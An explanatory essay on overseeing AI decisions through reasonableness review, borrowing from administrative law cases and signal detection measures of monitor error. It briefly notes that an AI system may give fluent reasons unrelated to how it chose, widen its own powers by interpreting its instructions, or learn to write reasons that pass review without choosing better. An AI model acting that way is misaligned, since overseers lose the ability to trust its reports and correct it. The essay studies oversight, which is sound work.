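# Overseeing AI decisions by checking reasonableness when correctness cannot be verified

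## What does it mean to review a decision for reasonableness?

A reviewer can judge whether a decision was reasonable without first working out what the best decision would have been. The reviewer asks whether a competent person could have defended the choice on the evidence available at the time. Courts review government agencies this way, and medicine applies a similar standard to doctors. The method matters for AI because people now give AI systems decisions whose results will not be known for years, or which lie outside the expertise of whoever is in charge. A person, an institution or another AI model must still oversee these decisions by approving or refusing them.

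The alternative is correctness review, in which the overseer works out the right answer independently and compares the decision with it. *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary of a leading judgment, written by staff of the Supreme Court of Canada, explains that Canadian law treats a question as having a single right answer under the "correctness" standard, while there can be several acceptable outcomes under the "reasonableness" standard. A court reviewing for reasonableness has to accept any of those outcomes, even one it would not have chosen. Lawyers call giving this weight to someone else's decision "deference".

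### Three bridges

When an answer can be checked, correctness review is the better tool. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can check every line, and nobody needs to ask whether the proof was a sensible attempt. A forecast of next winter's electricity demand cannot be checked until spring, so an overseer who must act in autumn needs another way to judge it, and can find out later how well that worked. Some decisions can never be checked for correctness, because that would require seeing what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen otherwise.

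Suppose a city has money to repair one of three bridges this year and asks an AI system to choose. Mill Bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day and has moderate corrosion. Ferry Bridge carries only 6,000, but ambulances depend on it to reach the hospital, and inspectors have found a growing crack in a main girder. Park Bridge carries little traffic and passed its last inspection. Some engineers would argue for Mill and others for Ferry, but none would argue for Park. Mill and Ferry make up the defensible range, the set of decisions that competent people could justify given the same evidence and aims.

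The system picks Mill, and the city repairs it. The city can't observe the same ten years with Ferry repaired instead. Even if Ferry has to close the following spring, the city can't tell whether repairing Mill was the wrong choice, because it doesn't know what would have happened to Mill without repairs.

### Judging by what was known beforehand

A decision can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. Suppose the crack in Ferry's girder spreads far faster than any engineer predicted, and the bridge has to close for two years. Choosing Mill was a mistake in hindsight, but nothing in the inspection reports indicated that. An unreasonable decision can also turn out right. Suppose the system had picked Park because it misread an inspection date, and the repair crew then discovered that the river had washed out the foundations. The city would have been lucky, but it would still have good reason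 not to trust the system with next year's choice.

People find it hard to judge a decision only by what was known when it was made. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even though the information available beforehand was the same. In the essay *Process Orientation*, a manager at the company Wave describes trying to resist this bias. The manager assesses staff by asking whether each of their decisions was right given what they knew, and quotes a colleague's basketball maxim, "judge the shot while the ball is in the air." Most shots miss, so a single miss is weak evidence about the shooter's ability. Similarly, a disciplined poker player can lose for a long time while playing well.

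If results never counted, though, nobody could tell a good way of deciding from a bad one. The manager accepts this and treats results across many decisions as evidence about which ways of deciding tend to work. That is a fair answer for software teams, which make hundreds of small decisions and soon see the results. It is a weaker answer for bridges, where evidence builds up over decades, and it gives almost no help with a decision that nobody will face twice.

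The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew the same distinction in a paper he gave to colleagues at Harvard in 1956, which the *Harvard Law Review* published as *Discretion* (2013). His example is a hostess deciding whether to lay her best silver knives, which are beautiful but heavy and blunt. Afterwards she can defend her choice by explaining what she weighed, whom she asked and which similar cases she remembered. Hart called this justification. She can also point to the success of the dinner, which he called vindication. Her choice can be justified even if the dinner goes badly.

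### Why more than one answer can be defensible

The hostess has no clearly right answer because she wants a pretty table, some admiration, and comfort for an elderly judge with shaky hands, and no rule ranks these aims. Hart thought lawmakers were in the same position because they do not know all the facts about the future and have not fully settled what they want. The city has both problems. Nobody knows how fast the crack in Ferry's girder will grow, and the council has never decided how to weigh a small risk to 40,000 drivers against a larger risk to 6,000 and the loss of the route to the hospital.

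Vague instructions widen the range further. Suppose the council told the AI system to repair "the most urgent" bridge. Hart (1958) used a rule forbidding vehicles in a park to illustrate the difficulty. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy automobile. A general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by what he called "a penumbra of debatable cases", where someone has to decide whether the word applies. A bridge with a sagging deck would clearly be "urgent" and Park clearly is not, but Mill and Ferry are both in the penumbra. The council could have written an exact rule instead, such as "repair the bridge with the lowest inspection score". Rane (2024) describes the trade-off in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. A speed limit of 25 miles per hour is easy to apply but ignores circumstances, whereas a ban on excessive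 speed in bad weather takes account of them but leaves more to judgment.

Reasonableness review still rules some decisions out. In *Discretion*, Hart placed discretion between whim and the mechanical application of a rule. Someone who picks a martini over a sherry because he likes it better offers no principle for others to criticise. Someone who needs to sharpen a pencil, and finds a knife in a drawer of spoons and forks, has only one sensible option. When only one option is defensible, as with the pencil, reasonableness review and correctness review give the same result.

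Counting what most people do would also be the wrong way to find the range. Rane points out that the reasonable person of American law is not the average person, since an average driver may sometimes text at the wheel and a reasonable one would not. Rane also argues that AI research should consider the type of mistakes a system makes as well as the number. If Mill turns out to have been the wrong choice, a good engineer might have made the same mistake. Choosing Park because of a misread date is a different and more worrying type of mistake, even if both cost the city the same.

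### Knowing where the range ends

An overseer therefore needs to know less to review a decision for reasonableness than to review it for correctness. They must know where the range of reasonable decisions ends, but not which decision within it is best. In Hart's example of railway rates, a regulator who must set a "fair" rate can confidently rule out one so high that it exploits the public's need for trains, or so low that nobody would run them, even without being able to name the ideal rate. Between those limits, the word "fair" gives little guidance.

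The overseer does not need to know the full range of reasonable decisions. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the judgment behind the plain-language summary, the majority told courts to ask only whether the decision in front of them was unreasonable, and not to try to establish the "range" of conclusions open to the decision-maker. A reviewer of the bridge decision could likewise ask what is wrong with choosing Mill, without listing every choice that would have passed.

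Reviewing a decision for reasonableness still takes knowledge. A reviewer who cannot read an inspection report cannot see why Park is out of the question. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they note that auditing a system's logs helps only if it can establish what happened. It is an open question how much an overseer must know to recognize where the defensible range ends, and whether anyone can measure that range for the decisions AI systems make.

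### Result, reasons and procedure

An overseer looking for that edge can examine the result, the reasons and the procedure. The result is the choice itself, here Mill Bridge. The reasons are the justification the system gives the overseer, whether or not that justification produced the decision. The procedure is what the system did to reach the decision, such as which inspection reports it opened and whether it asked the district engineer about the crack. To check any of these, the overseer needs the record, which is the evidence and documents the decision-maker had at the time.

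A decision can pass on one and fail on another. Suppose the system picks Ferry, a defensible result, but explains that Ferry is the oldest of the three bridges when the city's files show it is the newest. Under Canadian law, a court could set aside a decision like that. Where the law requires reasons, the Supreme Court of Canada held, even an otherwise reasonable outcome "cannot stand if it was reached on an improper basis". The majority cited an earlier case involving Delta Air Lines, in which the court set a decision aside because of the reasoning behind it, although the outcome itself may have been reasonable. The flaw must be central to the decision, not a minor slip. Fair procedure is a further duty, and how much it demands varies with the circumstances.

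Checking only the result would catch the choice of Park but miss the muddle about Ferry's age. Checking the reasons would catch the muddle, provided the written reasons are related to how the system chose. An overseer cannot assume this of an AI system that can write a fluent case for any of the three bridges. Some developers try to deal with the problem earlier by training a model on judgments of its steps instead of its final result, a method they call process supervision.

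### Two kinds of error

An overseer can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is approving a decision outside the defensible range, and a false rejection is rejecting one inside it. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are unreasonable. If it rejects 80 of the unreasonable decisions and 90 of the 900 reasonable ones, it makes 20 false acceptances and 90 false rejections.

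| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable decisions | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unreasonable decisions | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 decisions that go ahead, 20 (2.4%) are unreasonable, compared with 10% without review. But 90 of the 170 rejected decisions, more than half, are reasonable.

The 2.4% also depends on how often the decision-maker is unreasonable. If the same overseer reviews a worse AI system that makes 300 unreasonable decisions in every 1,000, the overseer will approve 60 of them along with 630 reasonable ones. Then 8.7% of the approved decisions are unreasonable, even though the overseer is as accurate as before.

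A single accuracy score doesn't show most of this. The overseer in the table judges 890 of 1,000 decisions correctly, but an overseer that approved everything without looking would judge 900 correctly.

Nobody can fill in such a table for real bridge repairs because no list exists of which choices were unreasonable. Researchers usually test overseers on tasks with known answers instead, where a false acceptance means approving a wrong answer and a false rejection means rejecting a right one. They can then count the errors, but these tasks have a single right answer, while a reasonableness review allows a range of acceptable ones, so the results apply only partly to it.

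### Sensitivity and threshold

Two separate things determine how many errors of each kind an overseer makes. Sensitivity is how well it can tell good decisions from bad ones. The threshold is how readily it rejects. The distinction comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with how people pick out a signal from noise, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind, in which overseers search for cues that something is wrong. (In machine learning "sensitivity" often means just the share of bad cases caught. Here it means the power to separate bad from good.)

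*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas. Let H be the share of bad decisions that the overseer rejects and F the share of good decisions that it rejects. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the overseer in the table, H is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so d′ is about 2.12 and c about 0.22. A lower c means a readier rejection.

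If the same overseer becomes stricter but no better at telling good decisions from bad, d′ stays at 2.12. To catch 95 of the 100 bad decisions, it then has to reject about 285 of the good ones. It catches 15 more bad decisions than before but wrongly rejects 195 more good ones. Only greater sensitivity, through better evidence or more expertise, could reduce both kinds of error at once.

How strict an overseer should be depends on how common bad decisions are and what is at stake. By the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, if there are nine good decisions for every bad one and the stakes are equal, an overseer should reject only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear with a bad decision as with a good one. The overseer in the table rejects at a ratio of about 1.6, which would be right if a bad decision had between five and six times as much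 at stake as a good one. For a bridge that might collapse, a city would probably want to be even stricter.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who check AI output can have the same overall score but quite different thresholds, a "hidden bias" that experts in the subject also showed. AI overseers' thresholds also move. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, and collected 4,551 usable judgments. The evidence of each error was always on screen, but the account of the checking that came with the recommendation varied from none at all to a detailed walkthrough.

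The models caught nearly every error whichever account they saw. But when the customer reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant's name, false rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the models became more inclined to reject recommendations, with c dropping from −0.94 to −1.59. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad, measured by d′, hardly changed, going from 2.42 to 2.66. Most of the shift came from three open-weight models, while two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus barely changed. Chen and colleagues also calculated the effect on 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. The detailed account prevented 7 missed errors and added 105 false rejections, so it was worth having only if a missed error was more than about fifteen times as harmful as a false rejection.

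## How do courts review expert decisions without remaking them?

In 1887 the US Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways, because judges and legislators could not set rates quickly or skillfully enough. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces a lasting difficulty back to that decision. A government that hires experts to handle subjects others don't understand still needs someone to check them, and the checking often falls to judges, who know the law but not the subject. Judges can then be tempted to defer to the experts. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," while the Supreme Court was discussing a technical dispute over emissions.

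Courts in the United States, England and Canada leave the decision to the agency and check how the agency reached it. Review would be pointless if judges always accepted the agency's answer. But if they worked out every answer afresh, they would be making decisions they are less qualified to make and overriding the legislature's choice of who should decide.

### From fresh review to *Wednesbury*

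Lawyers call the strictness of a review its "standard". The table lists the standards from strictest to most lenient and shows how each applies to the AI system's choice of Mill Bridge.

| Standard | What the reviewer asks | Applied to the choice of Mill |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review (*de novo*) | What is the right answer? The original decision carries no weight. | Which bridge would I repair? If Ferry, the choice of Mill fails. |
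| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person accept the evidence in the record as enough to support this finding? | Do the inspection reports support the finding that Mill is corroding? |
| Arbitrary and capricious | Did the decision-maker look at the relevant evidence and explain how it led to the choice? | Did the system deal with the ambulance route, and do its reasons lead to Mill? |
| *Wednesbury* unreasonableness | Is this a decision that no reasonable authority could have made? | Would every sensible city have refused to choose Mill? |

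In fresh review, a court decides for itself whether the agency's decision was correct. The "arbitrary and capricious" test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how US agencies work. Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Agency Decisions* reprints the relevant section, under which a court must strike down what an agency has done if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or unlawful in some other way. When a dispute is about facts, American judges often treat this test and the substantial-evidence test as nearly the same.

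The most lenient standard, known as *Wednesbury* unreasonableness, comes from the England and Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A cinema owner challenged a condition in its licence for Sunday showings that banned children under fifteen, even with an adult. Lord Greene, the senior judge, first asked whether the town council had considered what it was bound to consider and ignored what was irrelevant. Children's welfare was plainly relevant. If the council passed that test, he held, a court could intervene only if the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have reached it, and proving that "would require something overwhelming". His example, from an earlier case, was a teacher dismissed for having red hair. He pointed out that judges would themselves disagree about children and Sunday cinema,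 and that Parliament had not asked them to choose between the views.

Nothing in Lord Greene's judgment turned on how well the council had explained itself. American courts ask for more than that.

### Seatbelts, airbags and the four grounds

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). It arose from Standard 208, a rule that from 1967 required seatbelts in every new car. Too few people wore them, so officials turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. These were airbags and automatic belts, which were fixed to the door and closed around the passenger. The government imposed the passive-restraint requirement, amended it, withdrew it and imposed it again over about sixty official notices. The 1977 version required one of the two devices in all cars by the 1984 model year. The agency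 in charge, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

In 1981, under a new president, the agency repealed the requirement. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. Manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could unhook most of these belts once and leave them unhooked. The agency said that it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that compliance would cost about $1 billion. State Farm, an insurance company, and an association of insurers challenged the repeal in court.

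The Supreme Court agreed that its review was narrow and that it could not substitute its judgment for the agency's. It then gave four grounds on which a court would normally find a rule arbitrary:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had;
- the decision is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

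All nine justices agreed that the repeal was invalid because the agency had not written one sentence about requiring airbags instead of repealing the rule. If the trouble was that people would unhook their belts, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting those belts and require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. The Court did not order the agency to require airbags, and it accepted that no agency can discuss every conceivable alternative. But airbags were one of the two devices in the existing rule, so the agency could not drop the whole rule without discussing them.

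The justices split five to four over the belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency gave these surveys little weight because the cars in them would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. The majority deferred to the agency's expertise on that judgment, but objected that its reasoning left out the effect of inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until someone unhooks it. The agency's own studies had found that inertia helped to explain why so few people wore belts. With automatic belts, inertia would favour wearing them, especially among the 20% to 50% of motorists who already buckled up now and then. The agency had not addressed this point, though it might have had an answer.

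Pierce (2026), a summary by a scholar of administrative law, describes the fault as a finding of fact that was inconsistent with the evidence. The Court was milder, saying that it was not upsetting the agency's view of the facts but that those facts did not justify repeal without a further step. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, thought the agency had explained itself well enough on these belts, and that a change of administration is a fair reason for an agency to weigh costs and benefits differently. Both groups applied the same test to the same record, but in signal detection terms, the dissenters had a higher threshold for rejecting the agency's decision.

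The Court sent the matter back, and the agency could repeal the rule again if it gave a rational explanation. The government instead adopted a new standard that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986.

### The same grounds applied to a bridge

Suppose the AI system picks Mill Bridge and gives the city a page of reasons. A reviewer could reject the decision if the page shows that the system preferred Mill because the work would finish before the council election, a factor the council never asked it to weigh. The reviewer could also reject it if the page leaves out the ambulances that depend on Ferry, or describes the crack in Ferry's girder as stable when the last two inspections recorded growth. Implausibility is the only ground for rejection that concerns the result itself, and it rules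 out choosing Park.

Some of these faults take more knowledge to spot than others. Anyone who can read the file can compare what the system wrote about the crack with what the inspectors wrote. Noticing that the ambulances are missing is harder, because the reviewer must already know that they matter or hear it from someone who does.

A reviewer could also look too hard for omissions, since every decision leaves something out. Someone could object to the choice of Mill because the system never considered bats roosting under the deck. The Court's wording guards against this to some extent, because an omission counts only if the agency *entirely* failed to consider an *important* aspect of the problem. The airbags were in the rule that the agency was repealing, and the ambulance route is in the city's own file, but nothing in that file mentions bats.

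### Only the agency's own reasons count

In the seatbelt case, the lawyers defending the repeal gave the Supreme Court new arguments against requiring airbags, including that airbags were difficult to fit in small cars and that the public might be hostile to them. The Court refused to consider these arguments because the agency had not based its decision on them.

That refusal follows the U.S. Supreme Court's rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates the securities markets, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission made them surrender those shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, while other holders of preferred shares received stock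 in the new company. It explained that the courts had long forbidden people in such positions of trust to trade in this way. The Supreme Court found that the earlier cases did not go that far. The Commission's lawyers then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the Commission might have made such a rule based on its experience, but it had not done so, and the Court would not uphold the order on that ground.

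This rule is stricter than the ones courts apply to legislatures and lower courts. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the U.S. Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may uphold a lower court that was right for the wrong reason. The justices explained in *Chenery* that an appeal court can supply the missing legal reason because deciding the law is its own job. Congress gave the policy judgment to the agency, so a judge who thinks up a better argument for the agency's choice is making a decision that belongs to the agency. The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), with a narrow exception for cases where there is not the slightest doubt what the agency would decide the second time.

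Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in 1943, wrote that the Court could make the Commission "use more words", but he could not see how more words would make its purpose any clearer. Later events gave him some support. When the case returned in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the justices upheld the order.

*Chenery* therefore settles who must give the reasons and when. It does not establish that the reasons are sincere, since an agency can carefully document a pretext. For the bridge, the rule would require the reviewer to judge the page of reasons that the system submitted with its decision. If those reasons are poor, the reviewer should not improve them, or ask the system for better ones and then use those to approve the original decision. Overseers of AI will find this rule easy to break, because a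 chatbot supplies another argument whenever it is asked.

### Justification, transparency and intelligibility

According to Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, the Supreme Court used to tell judges to try to uphold officials' decisions, even by writing extra reasons for them, which *Chenery* forbids in the United States. A judge could end up as the official's "ghostwriter". The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2019 with *Vavilov*.

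Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies posing as Canadians. After the FBI exposed his parents, the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of foreign governments' diplomats, representatives and employees. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the Registrar could not reasonably apply the exception to children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges or immunities.

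The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada used the case to name three hallmarks of a reasonable decision: justification, transparency and intelligibility. Roughly, the facts and the law must support the decision, the reasons must show how the official arrived at it, and a reader must be able to follow them. A judge must be able to trace a path from the evidence to the conclusion without meeting a fatal flaw, but should not go on a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error". Reasons that repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then state a result rarely provide such a path. An AI system could easily write that it had "carefully weighed traffic, structural condition and emergency access" and concluded that Mill was the most urgent. That explanation would not be transparent, because it doesn't show how the facts led to the conclusion.

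If only results count, a judge who sets aside a defensible result because of the reasoning behind it has made a false rejection. The majority accepted such rejections because it thought an official owes the people affected an actual justification, not just a result that someone could have justified. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, the court normally sends the decision back, and the official may reach the same result again with better reasons, which limits the harm. Two of the nine judges still objected that the majority had left courts too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own.

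Later cases have kept to this approach. According to a law firm's bulletin on Mondaq, the Supreme Court found the decision in *Pepa v. Canada* unreasonable partly because the decision-maker relied on precedents without explaining why they applied. The Federal Court of Canada (2026) still calls reasonableness review "deferential, but robust".

*Vavilov* also changed the basis for deference. Canadian judges used to ask whether an official knew more about the question than they did. Now they defer because the legislature chose that official to make the decision, and they consider expertise only when they read the official's reasons.

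### American law since 2024

For forty years American courts also deferred to agencies on what the law meant. Under the 1984 case *Chevron*, a court had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024). The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024, when it held by six votes to two that judges must use independent judgment to decide whether an agency has stayed within its legal authority (SCOTUSblog, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*).

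Since *Loper Bright*, courts have reviewed an agency's reading of a federal statute for correctness. The majority reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning and that any other reading is impermissible. Hart would have found that hard to square with his penumbra of debatable cases, in which someone has to choose a meaning. *Loper Bright* did not extend the change to facts and policy. The Cato Institute, which campaigned against *Chevron*, quotes the Court's statement that the Administrative Procedure Act "does mandate that judicial review of agency policymaking and factfinding be deferential". Bolinder (2026) argues that a court should first settle what authority Congress gave the agency, and only then ask whether the agency used it arbitrarily.

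A city could split its review of the bridge decision in the same way. The council would decide what "the most urgent" bridge means, and would defer to the system only on which bridge fits that description. This split is attractive for overseeing AI because a system that interprets its own instructions can widen its own powers. Canadian courts, by contrast, normally review even an official's reading of a statute for reasonableness, as they did in *Vavilov*, and reserve correctness review for constitutional questions and a few others.

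The Supreme Court reinforced deference on technical matters a year after *Loper Bright*. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned the environmental study for a planned railway in Utah. The justices told lower courts to defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of such a study, as long as those choices were reasonable. Caputo reads the ruling as cutting the procedural burden on agencies.

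The largest change since then concerns who controls the agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The ruling does not change how judges review an agency's reasons, and Bolinder, writing in August 2026, still treats *State Farm* as the test. It is less certain how strong that test will remain. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) urges the Court to keep applying a strong version.

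### Would the same tools work on AI?

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that overseers of AI should borrow from this body of law. He is writing about AI systems that help govern other AI systems, but the argument applies more widely. Agencies know more than the courts and legislatures that oversee them, and they sometimes drift from their original purpose. Advanced AI systems pose both problems. Judges who cannot tell whether an agency was right can still check that it gave reasons and considered the whole record. Caputo proposes requiring the same of AI systems and limiting what people delegate to them. For example, a company might let an AI system propose the level of risk at which a new model needs full safety testing, but it should give the system clear guidance and might leave the final decision to an accountable person.

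He thinks overseers of AI could do better than judges, because researchers can study a model's internal workings or read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and no court can do either with an official. He calls his analysis preliminary and says that in many areas administrative law does not fit the problems of AI. He overstates the law when he cites the 1947 *Chenery* decision to say that agencies must give their true reasons. *Chenery* stops an agency's defenders from relying on reasons invented afterwards, but that does not prove the original reasons were the agency's true ones.

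Of the ideas borrowed from administrative law, the record carries over best to AI. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on English administrative law to argue that reviewers need records of the whole process around a model, from the decision to commission it to the way staff use its output. Problems often begin outside the model. If the AI system chose Park because the city had given it an out-of-date inspection file, a reviewer could discover this from a list of the documents it received, but not by studying the model. Cobbe, Lee and Singh also warn that too much information can hide what matters, which is a serious risk with software that can log far more than anyone will read.

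Agencies are slower than AI systems, which is one of the differences that help courts. The car-restraint rule was repealed in 1981, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983, and the first cars under the new standard came in 1986. Caputo (2026) describes how changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, while officials worked through 700,000 public comments. Mark and Scher worry in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that such procedures are too slow for regulating AI. But the slowness also gives a court's ruling its force, because an agency that loses must spend months or years repairing its reasons, so it has cause to get them right the first time. An AI system can return a new page of reasons in under a minute, so sending its decision back puts almost no burden on it, while the reviewer has to start reading again.

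Agencies are also accountable outside the courts. Eidelson describes how a president can lose an election and officials face public criticism and questions from Congress. An AI system has no career or reputation to protect, so this pressure has to fall on whoever chose to use it. Deference in Canada rests on deliberate delegation, which *Vavilov* tells judges to respect. A council that votes to let an AI system choose the bridge has delegated deliberately, but an employee who pastes three inspection reports into a chatbot has not, and it is hard to see why a reviewer should defer to the chatbot's answer on that basis.

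An agency returns to court year after year with lawyers who remember the last case, and other agencies learned from *State Farm* what a judge would look for. A developer, by contrast, may replace an AI model within months, and a finding that the old version overlooked ambulance routes is weak evidence about the new one. While the version stays the same, a reviewer can give the system the same file with the crack in Ferry's girder removed and see whether its choice changes, which no court can do with an official. But if developers train a system on what reviewers approved in past reviews, it may learn to write acceptable reasons without making better choices.

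The justices in *State Farm* also had other people's arguments to weigh. Insurers with money at stake had attacked the agency's reasoning, car manufacturers had defended it, and a lower court had already pointed out the missing discussion of airbags. An engineer who reviews an AI system's choice alone, from the system's own page of reasons, has nobody to point out what the page omits. For the bridges, the hospital could point out omissions if the city told it about the choice of Mill and gave it time to object.

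## How well does court review work, and why does demanding reasons help?

Courts have reviewed agencies' reasons for decades, but it is hard to measure how well this works. The ideal study would take a few hundred agency decisions, establish which were unreasonable, and count how many of those the judges caught. No list of unreasonable decisions exists, so researchers have counted what they can observe, such as how often agencies win and whether different judges treat similar cases alike.

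### Wins, losses and what happens next

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* covers 1,558 agency readings of statutes that federal appeal courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when judges applied the now-abolished *Chevron* rule. But judges had some say in whether the rule applied, and those who already liked an agency's reading may have been more likely to apply it. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) compared periods with different rules. He used language models trained on legal experts' annotations to read the cases, and found no consistent link between the rule in force and agencies' success in court.

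The rules may have made a difference even if the win rate stayed flat. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, points out that if judges become stricter, an agency may drop its weakest plans, defend the others better and still win as often as before. Similarly, if an overseer rejects few of an AI system's decisions, the system could be good or the overseer could be lax.

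Counting wins also leaves out what agencies do after they lose. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, asked whether a court's ruling controls what the agency does next, as most administrative law assumes. Individual cases differ. The Securities and Exchange Commission came back to the Supreme Court with new reasons for the same order, while the repeal of the car-restraint rule was followed by a new requirement. Walker (2023) adds that the vast majority of agencies' rulings on individual claims never reach a federal court. Sending a ruling back therefore does the most good if the agency also changes how it handles other claims.

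### Judges' politics

Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, tested whether judges' political preferences affect which decisions they find arbitrary. They examined 653 cases from 1996 to 2006 in which federal appeal courts reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. They labelled an agency's decision liberal if a company was challenging it, and conservative if a union or public interest group was. They also read every case and corrected a few labels. Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, give the results:

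| Judges appointed by | Votes to uphold liberal decisions | Votes to uphold conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidents | 72% | 55% |
| Republican presidents | 58% | 72% |

The two columns contain different mixes of cases, since 94% of the labor board's decisions counted as liberal, compared with about half of the EPA's. Comparing figures within each column is therefore fairer than comparing them across columns.

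The agencies' liberal decisions, or their conservative ones, may really have been worse, and Sunstein and Miles accept that nobody can rule this out from the numbers alone. But this could excuse only one group of judges, since the two groups disagree. If both groups saw similar sets of liberal decisions and upheld 72% and 58% of them, their error rates must add up to at least 14 percentage points, whatever the true share of reasonable decisions. At least one group was therefore wrong in at least 7% of these votes. The real figure could be much higher, because the calculation leaves out every mistake that both groups made.

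The gap was widest when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Panels of Democratic appointees upheld liberal decisions 43 percentage points more often than conservative ones, while panels of Republican appointees upheld liberal decisions 29 points less often than conservative ones. The difference between the parties was much smaller on mixed panels. Sunstein and Miles suggest that like-minded judges may push one another toward more extreme positions, or that a colleague from the other party may point out when the majority is misapplying the test. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, but either would be a reason to choose AI overseers who don't all think alike.

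In 2008 they concluded that the results raise "grave doubts" about whether close review is a neutral safeguard, though politics did not dominate the judges' votes. Strauss (2008), in *Overseers or "The Deciders"*, replied that they may have mistaken the *State Farm* test for the cause of judges' politics. In his view, some politics is inevitable, and the test is just where it currently appears.

### Same courthouse, different odds

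Much larger differences appear among the officials who decide US asylum claims. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed asylum decisions at four levels, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In New York, judges' grant rates for Albanian applicants ranged from 5% to 96%.

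Clerks assign nearly all cases within a court without regard to their merits. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a later report by TRAC, a research centre that analyses government records, compares this to a drug trial. Judges in the same court who hear enough cases get the same mix, so the strength of the claims can't explain the gap between their decisions.

This still does not show which judge was right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that a judge far from the average may be the accurate one. The first Miami judge refused 95% of the Colombians and the second granted asylum to 88%. If their cases were alike, both judges could be within the defensible range only if at least 83% of the claims could defensibly have gone either way, which is hard to believe. Judging whether an applicant is telling the truth leaves room for disagreement, but probably not that much.

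All these judges' decisions were subject to the same review. An applicant who loses can go to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal appeal court, which must accept the earlier findings of fact unless no reasonable judge could have agreed with them. Such a lenient test will leave most of the gap in place. The appeal courts also differed, with one about twelve times as likely as another to send back cases of applicants from the same fifteen countries, although regional differences between applicants could explain some of that.

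Checking that was stricter on paper did not guarantee consistency either. Asylum officers, who hear many claims before a judge does, all take the same basic course, and a supervisor reviews every decision. In one regional office, only one of 64 officers had a grant rate more than 50% above or below the office average, but in another office 27 of 53 did. One officer in the second office granted none of the 273 Chinese cases they decided.

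### What a judge can learn from reasons they can't assess

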